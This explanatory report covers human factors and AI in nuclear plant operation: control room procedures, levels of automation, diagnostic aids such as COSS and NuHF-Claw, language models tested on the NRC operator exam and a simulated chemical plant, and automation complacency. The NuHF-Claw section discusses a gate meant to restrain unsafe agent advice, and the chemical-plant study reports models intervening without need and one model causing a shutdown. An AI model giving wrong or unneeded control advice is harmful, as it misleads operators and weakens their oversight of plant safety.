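# Human factors and knowledge management in AI-supported nuclear plant operation

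## What do reactor operators do, and where does AI enter their work?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how the design of equipment, procedures and jobs makes error more or less likely. In a nuclear power plant, it mainly concerns the operators who run the reactor from a control room. Knowledge management is the work of keeping the knowledge staff need available as employees retire or move on, over a plant life that may reach 60 or 80 years. Plants now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search records and sort defect reports, and researchers are testing whether it can diagnose faults and advise operators.

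Evidence on how AI affects plant staff comes from three sources. Researchers have run simulator experiments with nuclear crews, mostly on conventional automation, which follows fixed rules. Others have tested AI systems on plant data with no operators present. Plant offices have begun to report experience with AI tools for documents. A result from one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another. For instance, a diagnostic model's accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence of what a tired crew would do with its output on a night shift.

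### The crew, its alarms and its procedures

*Human Factors for Advanced Reactors* (Boring, 2023), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that a US control room works much as it did when commercial nuclear power began. Several licensed operators work under a shift supervisor. The operator at the controls handles the reactor, and the balance-of-plant operator looks after the steam and water systems, the turbine and the generator. A control room supervisor reads out the procedure and directs them both. Field operators inspect equipment outside the control room and turn valves that can't be moved remotely. Reactor operators train for years before they receive a licence.

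Crews speak to each other in a fixed pattern called three-way communication. The supervisor says what the procedure requires, the operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. When an operator reports something important, the supervisor repeats it back. The routine takes a few seconds and gives two people a chance to notice a mistake before anyone touches a control.

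Operators spend much of a shift watching the plant's indicators. They also respond to alarms (a light or a line on a screen, usually with a sound, when a measured value leaves its permitted range) and occasionally act to hold the plant steady or change its state. Nearly all of these actions follow a written procedure. Normal operating procedures cover planned work such as starting the reactor, changing power and shutting down. Abnormal operating procedures cover faults that a crew can often correct while the plant keeps running, such as the loss of a pump or a failed sensor. Emergency operating procedures apply after a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) or once safety systems have started. They take the crew through checks that the nuclear reaction has stopped, that water covers the fuel and that heat is leaving the core. Heat removal matters because fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive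 decay long after shutdown.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, made all this a safety subject. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and then stuck. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group TMIA, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the system lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes. The emergency cooling system came on as designed. But the operators did not realise that they had a loss-of-coolant accident, as Physics Today reported from the official inquiry, and they did not leave the injection pumps running. The inquiry, by a President's Commission, found that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and that some key indicators were placed where the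 operators could not see them. The Commission noted that Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised the danger of too many alarms during design but had never resolved it. A shift supervisor told the Commission that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The commissioners found that the operators had made errors, but concluded that with such deficiencies an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

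### From panels to screens

The control boards of that generation have alarms at the top, indicators below them and controls at the bottom. Operators stand in front of them, and everyone in the room sees the same information. Analogue parts have since become hard to obtain. Boring explains that many plants had stocked spares for a 40-year life and then extended their licences. On a digital workstation, the operator sits at a desk and moves between screens, and the supervisor can call up the same screen elsewhere.

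Procedures are also moving from paper to computers. Some computer-based procedures only display the text and keep the operator's place in it. More elaborate ones show the plant reading that a step requires, put the control for the equipment next to the instruction, or carry out the step. In 2023, Boring described US plants as still working from paper. Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia have since entered service with screen-based control rooms, and the French reactors at Chooz and Civaux have used computerised procedures for more than two decades.

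Boring expects operators to speak to each other less often once each has the procedure at his or her own desk, so a second person would less often hear of an action before it happens. An upgrade can also move work from the crew to the machine. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024), a US Department of Energy research programme, documented a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade that changed automation levels, so the design work had to include an analysis of which functions to assign to people and which to the system.

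### Who decides: one procedure step at five levels

The level of automation is the share of a task that the machine performs, where the task includes gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do and acting. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) sets out the five-level scale that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use when reviewing control room designs: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. The third and fourth levels are close to what human factors researchers call management by consent and management by exception.

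A single emergency step shows the differences. Suppose a reactor has just tripped. Its steam generators are tall vessels in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. They carry heat away from the core as long as they hold enough of this second supply. A simplified step might be to check the water level in steam generator A and, if it is below 30 per cent, to open the feedwater valve further.

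| Level | What happens at this step | Position of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator reads the gauge, compares it with 30 per cent and opens the valve. | In the loop |
| Shared | The computer-based procedure displays the level and marks it as too low. The operator opens the valve. | In the loop |
| By consent | The software proposes to open the valve and waits. It acts only after the operator approves. | In the loop |
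| By exception | The software announces that it will open the valve in 30 seconds, and does so unless the operator stops it. | On the loop |
| Autonomous | The software opens the valve. The operator may see the change on a display. | On the loop, or out of it |

A person in the loop decides each case, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop has little or no part in operation. Management by consent and management by exception can look alike on the screen, since both show the operator a proposed action and a button. But if the system proposes opening a valve and the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is dealing with another alarm, the valve stays closed under management by consent and opens under management by exception.

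A vendor who promises an "autonomous" reactor could mean either of two things, and the operator's job would be quite different in the two cases. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, compares the NRC's five levels with a second NRC scale, for AI. Level 0 on the AI scale means the plant does not use AI. At Levels 1 and 2, AI assists or augments a human decision, and at Level 3 the machine decides under human supervision. At Level 4 it decides with no human intervention, whereas autonomous operation on the older scale still leaves people to monitor the plant and act as a backup.

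Decision support software interprets plant data or documents and offers a diagnosis or a recommendation, while a person takes the action. It is hard to place on either scale because it may do nearly all of the interpreting and none of the acting. At the feedwater step, a diagnostic program might attribute the low level in generator A to a broken pipe and recommend that the crew isolate the generator instead of feeding it. The operator would still be in the loop and move the valve, but would be acting on the program's judgement.

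### Written and tacit knowledge

The feedwater step records the limit, the valve and the direction, so anyone who can read it has this written knowledge. A plant holds much more written knowledge in drawings, maintenance histories, licensing documents and condition reports, which are internal records of defects and anomalies. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not written down, and may find hard to put into words. When an operator adds cold feedwater, steam bubbles in the steam generator collapse, and the indicated level can fall before it rises. Textbooks cover this effect, but operators learn largely through practice on the unit or its simulator how far to open a particular valve and how long to wait before suspecting another problem.

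Some of this know-how depends on the equipment. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, human factors specialists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) observe that for decades operators built their expertise by handling analogue controls, reading local indicators and noticing cues such as vibration or sound. In the advanced reactors now in development, they will supervise automated systems through screens and may perform few manual actions in routine operation. A program that searches documents cannot make up for the lost practice, since it can retrieve only what somebody wrote down.

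### Where plants use AI in late 2026

AI has entered US plants on a large scale through work with documents. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed, in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered the chance that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. "Operations" here mostly means paperwork. Plants produce large numbers of documents to demonstrate compliance and to record how they dealt with problems, and the AI tools help staff search these documents and prepare new ones.

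Generative AI, which writes text in response to requests, was reportedly first installed on site at a US nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon in California, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The software company Atomic Canyon announced that installation in November 2024. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) and several industry bodies made a document assistant, NIVA, available across the North American fleet. Nuclearn sells software that assesses condition reports, which plants have traditionally kept a team of people to do, according to its co-founder in Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*. These tools appeal partly because engineers and other technical staff are in short supply, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also reported.

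The figures for adoption are rough. Latitude Media counts more than 65 reactors worldwide with Nuclearn's platform, whereas IT之家 gives the company's own figure as more than 65 US partners. A plant's adoption of a tool also does not show how many of its staff use it, or for what. The IAEA wrote in 2025 that most proposed AI applications at nuclear plants were still in pilot phases. Document assistants have since moved beyond that stage, but other applications may not have. The IAEA publication also includes an annex on a framework for "intelligent" nuclear plants from the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company, so interest extends beyond the United States.

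Besides handling documents, AI is used to predict conditions in the reactor. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with two US operating companies, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, on a program that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, the margins that protect the fuel from overheating. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the IAEA gave them an award for it in September 2025. The IAEA also describes a model that predicts how much moisture the steam carries from these reactors towards the turbine, and reports that plants use the predictions to plan core reloads and schedule operations. Such predictions influence how operators run the plant, but they reach operators through engineers and a plan, so someone has time to check the numbers.

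In the control room, AI advice is still limited to research and product plans. Nuclear News' *Making AI fit for purpose* (2024) reported that Argonne National Laboratory has worked on a diagnostic tool that would explain faults to operators in real time. In August 2026, Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator firm GSE Solutions announced AI features for instructors in training simulators. Nuclearn also intends to build decision support for operators.

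AI does not operate the controls of commercial reactors in the United States, and opinions differ on whether it should. Trey Lauderdale, the head of Atomic Canyon, expects people to remain part of plant operation for a very long time and does not want machines to make decisions that could affect it, according to IT之家. By contrast, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy showed a slide at an IAEA symposium in December 2025 that estimated human intervention in normal operation at less than five per cent, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. That is a forecast about plants that do not yet exist, and Boring judged in 2023 that nobody had a ready, reusable demonstration of control without people.

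### The tests at PUR-1

The published US tests of AI control on a live reactor come from research reactors, chiefly PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana. PUR-1 dates from 1962 and produces enough power to run about ten microwave ovens. Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* reports that the university converted it from analogue to digital control in 2019. In 2023 the laboratory of Stylianos Chatzidakis completed a digital twin, a simulation that receives live readings from the reactor's sensors. The researchers have used it to predict changes in how steadily the reactor produces power, with a reported accuracy of 99 per cent, and have used reactor data to train models that detect cyberattacks. These systems monitor the reactor and make predictions but do not move its control rods.

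In a later test, in July 2026, AI did move a control rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a link between computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the best result. The system positioned an auxiliary control rod to even out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override it throughout.

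A related Purdue project shows more clearly how engineers try to confine such a system. In slides from March, Chatzidakis (2026) describes a staged design. One model identifies the state of the reactor, such as startup or constant power, while others look for anomalies in the sensor readings. Fixed rules written by people then restrict which control actions the system may consider. A learned model forecasts the effect of each remaining action, and a scoring system rates the forecasts. The system discards any action that would exceed a safety constraint and takes the highest-scoring action that remains.

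A commercial reactor produces on the order of a hundred thousand times as much power as PUR-1, and its fuel needs active cooling or a carefully designed passive system after shutdown. Success at Purdue is therefore weak evidence about control of a large plant, and even weaker evidence about operators. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the loop worked and that the safety systems could still override the model, but it gives no measurements of how closely staff monitored the model's adjustments or whether they would have noticed a bad one.

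## How does AI decision support for the control room work, and how good is its advice?

A slow coolant leak is a useful test of decision support in the control room, because it can continue for a long time before an alarm sounds. Idaho National Laboratory ran such a leak in its simulator to test a prototype called the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS). COSS gets its diagnoses from PRO-AID, a fault detection program developed at Argonne National Laboratory.

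### One slow leak, from sensor to operator

A pressurised water reactor continuously draws off a small stream of coolant, called letdown, then filters it, adjusts its chemistry and pumps it back. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator run in which a small leak opened in the letdown line while the plant was at full power.

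PRO-AID compares ordinary readings of pressure, flow and temperature with a model of the system. The model combines the layout of the pipes, pumps and valves with conservation equations, which state, for example, that in steady operation as much water must leave a section of pipe as enters it. The program also learns from data recorded while the plant runs steadily. If a flow meter shows less water than the model predicts, there may be a fault upstream or in the meter itself.

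A slow leak may take a long time to push any single reading past its alarm limit. In the simulator, PRO-AID identified such a leak within 18 seconds, while readings took 26 minutes to reach the plant's own alarm thresholds.

Identifying the fault was harder than detecting it. PRO-AID placed the leak somewhere between an isolation valve and the coolant filters but could not determine whether the line was broken or blocked. Both faults reduce flow downstream, so a program with few other readings can easily confuse them. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the imprecise location to the plant's limited instruments and warn that older plants may need more sensors before such systems work well.

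COSS then applied expert rules that link known faults to procedures and selected the loss-of-letdown procedure, which meant closing off the letdown line and keeping the plant running. On the system diagram, COSS highlighted the suspect components in yellow-green. It also described the fault in a text window and showed the procedure with live plant readings beside the steps. Its advice was the same for a break as for a blockage, so the doubt about the cause did not matter much. If the two had called for different responses, the crew would have had to determine the cause themselves.

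Before acting, the operator has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. The crew in this run pointed out that the operator should look at the reduced letdown flow, and that highlighted components might draw attention to the wrong information. Normally a crew starts from an alarm and works through diagnostic steps to find the cause. Ulrich and colleagues expect COSS to shorten this work considerably, since the crew need only verify the cause given by the software. But this also removes steps in which the crew would have considered other causes.

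A display that names only one fault also doesn't show whether another was nearly as likely. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that lists several candidate causes, each with a confidence level. For the letdown leak, it might list a broken line, a blocked line and a faulty flow meter. The operator can call up the readings that contributed most to each candidate and see how those readings have changed. A separate check indicates whether a faulty instrument could be producing the symptoms.

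The same display helps the crew choose a procedure. Each abnormal operating procedure has entry conditions, and the display shows current plant readings beside the values that would justify starting the procedure. It also estimates how long the crew have before the reactor trips. The leading diagnosis and how well the readings match the entry conditions are always visible, while most of the supporting detail appears on request. Cho and Lee chose these features to prevent errors such as missing an important alarm among many, trusting a broken sensor, confusing two causes or misjudging the time available.

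Their paper describes the design and implementation of the display but does not measure how operators perform with it. It also gives reasons why the diagnoses behind the display could fail in a real plant. AI models can behave unpredictably when an event was absent from their training data, faulty instruments can feed them wrong readings, and the simulator data used for training differ from plant data. These weaknesses also affect the confidence levels. A program trained on ten kinds of fault will typically divide its confidence among those ten even when the plant has a fault of an eleventh kind.

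### Nine licensed operators in a simulator

Ulrich and colleagues tested COSS with three crews of three licensed operators, all from the same plant. Two of the crews came to Idaho in August 2016 and worked in a simulator configured as their own control room. Each crew handled a loss of letdown with the existing analogue panels, with digital screens, and with digital screens plus COSS. In the scenario, a temperature controller failed and reduced the cooling of the letdown stream, which heated up until two valves closed automatically, at 135 and 138 degrees Fahrenheit.

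Before these sessions, the researchers ran PRO-AID on data exported from the simulator and built its output into the prototype, so the crews responded to a diagnosis prepared in advance rather than live. The study could not show whether COSS made them faster or more accurate. The report acknowledges that six operators were too few for reliable performance statistics. Each crew also met much the same fault several times, so practice could have explained an improvement. The researchers relied on discussions after each run, led by an independent human factors consultant.

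The operators liked having plant readings inside the procedure and wanted help with diagnosis. They did not want the system to carry out steps without their permission, which rules out management by exception but allows management by consent. They also asked to see how PRO-AID reached its conclusions so that they could check them. Some feared that an operator with the procedure on the control board would concentrate on it and lose track of the rest of the plant.

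A third crew took part in August 2017, when PRO-AID was connected to the simulator and diagnosed faults as they happened. Besides the letdown leak, these operators faced a failed reactor coolant pump seal that leaked too little to set off any alarm. PRO-AID detected the fault within a few seconds. After COSS alerted them, the operators examined the pump pressures and diagnosed the leak within two minutes. This is the report's best evidence for the whole chain, because the software detected the problem and the crew confirmed it from other readings, but it comes from only one crew and one fault.

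The researchers also showed this crew a simpler version of COSS for the turbine, with a few prepared scenarios and no working fault model. When a scenario involved a faulty sensor, COSS replaced the reading with an estimate and notified the operators in a message. This may be convenient, but it makes it harder for operators to check the software. If the software has wrongly identified a healthy sensor as faulty, the display will show an estimate that agrees with the software's diagnosis.

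The operators also saw a danger that a wrong diagnosis could direct attention away from the fault. Ulrich and colleagues reply that the operator can dismiss the warning, and that the display shows the suspect component among its neighbours, which should make a mistake easier to notice. None of the scenarios they describe contains a wrong diagnosis, so they did not test this reply.

PRO-AID was 26 minutes ahead of the alarms, but its lead over a crew may have been smaller because crews do not simply wait for alarms. An operator who happened to be watching the letdown flow might have noticed the fall long before the alarms sounded.

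### How often is an alarm right?

Researchers measured the Idaho detection times on faults they had planted. In a working plant, nearly every check finds nothing wrong, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms.

Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector has a sensitivity of 99 per cent, meaning that it catches 99 of every 100 faults, and it raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. The operators therefore see 1,098 alarms, and only 99 of them, or about 9 per cent, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

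P(fault, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

A vendor could truthfully describe this detector as 99 per cent accurate. In the table, the sensitivity stays at 99 per cent while the other two numbers change.

| How often a fault is present | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 checks | 0.1% | 50% |
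| 1 in 1,000 checks | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 1% | 0.1% |

The last row may be closer to plant conditions. A program that checks a system once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, and with a fault in every 1,000 checks the system would fail more than once a day. One fault in 100,000 checks would mean a failure about every ten weeks. (In practice, successive checks are related, and one faulty sensor can cause a long run of false alarms.)

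The same arithmetic shows how much an operator's check can help. In the first example, the operator could check the alarm against a second indication that is as reliable as the detector and independent of it. If that indication also points to a fault, the probability of a real fault rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. But two programs that read the same broken flow meter are not independent, so their agreement adds little evidence of a fault.

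Published accuracy figures are rarely enough to judge how good an AI system's advice is. Cho and Lee observe that studies of AI diagnosis generally report high accuracy in sorting predefined abnormal events. Such tests measure whether a model can tell one fault from another, but not how often it would interrupt a crew during months of normal operation.

### Language models and the operators' examination

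PRO-AID's raw output is not meant for people to read, and Ulrich and colleagues say it still has to be translated into the language of plant procedures. Language models could do some of that translation, and they can also answer follow-up questions. Researchers have begun to build them into agents, in which a language model calls on tools such as a document search or a plant simulator and uses the results to choose its next step. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) cite a 2025 paper in *Nuclear Engineering and Technology* on such an agent for reactor operation. They found that work on language models in the nuclear industry had mostly dealt with documents, maintenance and access to plant data, and had not tested the models against the standard for human operators.

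The researchers used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC gave prospective operators until 2021 to test their knowledge of reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. Each exam had 50 questions with four options, and candidates needed at least 80 per cent to pass, without rounding up. The researchers used all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. After leaving out three deleted questions, they had 697.

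Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4, an openly available Google model with 31 billion parameters, because a utility could run it on one workstation without a network connection. Utilities are often not allowed to send plant documents to an outside company's servers, which ruled out stronger commercial models. The scores apply to a fairly small model, and the best models available in 2026 might do considerably better.

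The researchers tested the model as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on material from a particular field. They fine-tuned it on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model, after removing any question whose text also appeared in the 14 papers. In some tests the model could also use passages retrieved from US Department of Energy handbooks, which the researchers had split either into fixed-length pieces or at section boundaries. Another version received such passages during fine-tuning as well.

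| Version of the model | Handbook passages | Questions right | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 51.9% | 0 |
| As released | Fixed length | 62.3% | 0 |
| As released | By section | 64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed length | 79.8% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | By section | 77.6% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | Fixed length | 77.5% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages | By section | 75.5% | 4 |

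Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent. Fine-tuning helped more than the handbooks did, and the best version came very close to the pass mark. It passed eight of 14 papers, about as many as expected from a candidate with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, who would pass roughly 58 per cent of 50-question papers. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the model passes the examination, and they write that a human candidate with this record would not count as reliably qualified.

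Some questions closely resembled the training material even after the researchers removed exact copies. When they left out 93 questions that might have been too similar, the best version passed nine papers instead of eight, and its overall score hardly changed. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain the result.

The best version answered 82.5 per cent of the text-only questions correctly but only 68.4 per cent of those with a figure, which matters in a control room because operators often work from diagrams. It scored 68 per cent on the 2015 boiling water reactor exam paper, more than 11 points below its average for that reactor type, although the model as released had scored only slightly below its usual level on it. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered some of the paper's topics poorly. They warn that an assistant with such a gap would not give noticeably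 less confident answers, though they did not measure confidence.

Even a passing score would have left most of an operator's job untested. The examination has no questions on emergency operating procedures or on technical specifications, the binding limits within which a plant must operate. To get a licence, a human candidate must also take a written examination on their own plant and an operating test. Each examination question gives the relevant facts and four answers, one of which is correct. In the letdown leak, the crew had to notice that something was wrong, judge which readings to believe, and act while the plant continued to change. The scoring also gave full credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning, but an operator who wants to check a recommendation needs the reasoning to be sound.

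### Reasoning models in a simulated chemical plant

Tests of language models in a running process are easier to find outside nuclear power. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, connected several language models to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a standard test case derived from a real industrial process. Reasoning models are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each model acted without an operator, so this was automation rather than decision support, but it still had to diagnose faults and choose responses as an adviser would.

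Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, prepared 13 situations and ran each three times with different measurement noise. In five, the plant's basic controls could cope and the right response was to do nothing. Another five would end in an automatic shutdown without intervention, and three required a change in the product that the basic controls could not deliver. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and safety margins, and it could try out an action in a simulator first. It could adjust control targets within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or shut the plant down. A separate program checked each proposal.

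The main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at a high reasoning setting, kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs, compared with 24 for the basic controls. But conventional advanced control, designed by engineers for this plant, also did so in all 39, and a simple table of rules did as well as the model when the table could use the same protective functions. The model's advantage was in diagnosis, where it identified the true cause in all 15 runs that threatened a shutdown, compared with two for the rule table.

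That diagnosis score is generous because Alhazmi counted a run as correct if the model gave the right cause at any point, and the software could consult the model up to 12 times in a run. An operator given several different diagnoses would not know which to believe. In one run, another model, GLM-5.2, identified the fault correctly, then changed its diagnosis and caused the plant to shut down.

Across four model configurations, the model intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the right response was to do nothing. Only one of these interventions led to a shutdown. In a control room, however, the crew would have received each one as a recommendation and, as with a false alarm, would have had to work out that it was unnecessary.

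The checking program missed the harmful decisions because it checked one action at a time. In the three of 156 runs that ended in a shutdown, each step looked acceptable on its own. An operator who approves a computer's proposals one by one under management by consent could miss harmful decisions for the same reason.

The model could also miss a problem shown in its input. In one situation the plant was supposed to change the composition of its product. The summary listed the target beside the measured value, but the main model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product stayed far from the target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two numbers to the summary, the model corrected the product every time. The way designers arrange the data may thus affect what a model reports or acts on.

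All these results come from a simulation, and Alhazmi did not compare them with results from human operators. A chemical plant also differs from a reactor in its hazards, rules and procedures. The experiment is a reason to take language models seriously for diagnosis, but its scores do not apply to a nuclear control room.

### NuHF-Claw: limiting the agent by the operator's state

One safeguard against wrong advice from an AI agent is to limit what the agent may do at risky moments. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this in digital control rooms. The paper focuses particularly on errors caused by the screens themselves, such as getting lost in menus or mistaking a control's mode.

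Like COSS, NuHF-Claw first diagnoses the disturbance from plant data. A neural network uses 33 measurements to identify the event that started it. Another component maps each step of the written procedure to the screens and buttons the operator will need. This map is meant to keep the language model from inventing steps, since any action it proposes must match a path that exists on the real interface.

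The system then estimates how the operator will perform by running a simulated operator through the same path. The simulation uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of how people perceive, remember and act, and produces a typical time for the task. NuHF-Claw represents the variation in real times around this value using a lognormal distribution with the shape parameter of 0.28 recommended in NRC guidance. From this distribution it derives a time-related error probability, which in the NRC's method is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available.

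Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task typically takes five minutes and the operator has eight. The chance of running out of time is then about 5 per cent, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ln(8/5)/0.28, or about 1.68. With ten minutes, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

A language model also assesses conditions other than lack of time that make mistakes more likely, such as a complex situation or a confusing display, and uses the same NRC method to turn them into a second error probability. A component called the Governance Safety Gate combines the two probabilities and the estimated workload into one risk figure. If the figure is low, the system may give minor help with moving between screens. If it is above a set threshold, the system may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve any action.

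The risk assessment can take up to 150 seconds. That would be quick enough for the letdown leak, where the alarms were 26 minutes away, but slow after a reactor trip, when the plant and the operator's workload can change a good deal in that time.

Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a simulator of a Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The paper's set-up section describes three graduate students carrying out shutdown procedures for 20 to 40 minutes each, with an incentive to work fast, but its discussion of the results mentions six participants. It does not describe any of them as licensed operators. The paper reports that the predicted task times closely matched the participants' recorded cursor movements, and that their questionnaire answers supported the workload estimates.

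These results concern the simulated operator. The paper reports no trial in which the agent gave dangerous advice and the gate held it back, although its abstract claims that the system can constrain unsafe recommendations. It also reports no comparison of decisions made with and without the gate. The estimate of the operator's state comes from a model of someone carrying out the procedure, so it would be much the same for a tired operator as for a fresh one. The researchers hope to add eye tracking and brain activity measurements later.

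A more basic problem with the design is that the gate estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake, not how likely the agent's advice is to be wrong. When the operator is overloaded, the system offers a suggestion and requires approval. This keeps authority with a person, but the operator must check most carefully when they have the least attention to spare. If they approve the suggestion without examining it, the gate adds very little protection.

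## What is automation complacency, and why does it matter for safety?

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It can go on for years without an accident, because most of a program's suggestions will be right and an operator who approves them without examining them will usually avoid trouble. Automation bias always involves an error, in which the operator follows a wrong automated recommendation or misses a problem because the automation did not report it.

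In an omission error, people fail to act because the automation gave no warning. Suppose a diagnostic program has caught every small leak for two years, and the crew no longer compare its output with the seal pressures on the reactor coolant pumps. If a seal then starts to leak and the program displays nothing, the crew miss the drifting pressures because nobody has opened the screen that shows them.

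In a commission error, people do something wrong because the automation recommended it. In the earlier example of the low level in steam generator A, suppose that the program diagnoses a broken steam pipe but the actual cause is a jammed feedwater valve. A broken steam pipe would normally lower the generator's pressure, but the pressure gauge is steady. The operator isolates the generator anyway, as the program recommends, and the plant loses one of its paths for removing heat from the core.

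Complacency could explain this second case if the operator never looked at the gauge. But he may have looked at it and decided it was faulty because the program's answer seemed so certain. In that case, he would have shown automation bias even though he checked.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave participants a run of correct advice during a simulated process control task. When the automation first failed, some participants received wrong advice and others received none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who get no advice at least know that they have to diagnose the fault themselves.

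### Bainbridge on the monitor's task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of poor monitoring, comes from the process industries. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

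Bainbridge drew on vigilance research, which tests how long people can watch for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for much longer than half an hour. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor for rare events, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

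A control room is busier than Mackworth's laboratory, because operators talk, carry out tests and answer alarms. The half-hour limit is most relevant to a display that hardly ever changes, such as the status line of a diagnostic program that finds nothing wrong.

Bainbridge's more serious argument is that monitoring the computer is an impossible task even for an operator whose attention never lapses. A plant installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than people can, or take more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

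This argument may not apply to decision support when the operator has time and other evidence, because checking a diagnosis can be much easier than making one. The crew in the Idaho simulator could hardly have found the leaking pump seal as fast as PRO-AID did, but they could confirm it from the pump pressures. The argument applies more strongly to a program that continually adjusts a control rod, as at PUR-1, because each adjustment is over before anyone could work out whether it was the best one.

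Monitoring also leaves the operator with a weaker picture of the plant's present state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation has no such period. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. In a pressurised water reactor, for instance, automatic make-up can hold the coolant level steady during a small leak, so an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong. (Bainbridge also expected unused skills to fade, which is a separate problem from complacency.)

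Taking over manual control can itself go wrong. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which an incomplete switch from automatic to manual rod control led to excessive reactor power and coolant pressure. The power rose within about 40 seconds. Nothing in the paper's short account suggests that the operators had stopped checking, so the incident is evidence about takeovers rather than complacency.

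### Attention and trust

Bainbridge's argument does not explain why the same person checks one system closely and another hardly at all. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. An operator whose detector is right in only 9 per cent of its alarms, as in the earlier calculation, will probably learn to ignore it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

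Parasuraman and Riley also described the abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain. Designers and managers therefore share some of the responsibility for poor monitoring in the control room.

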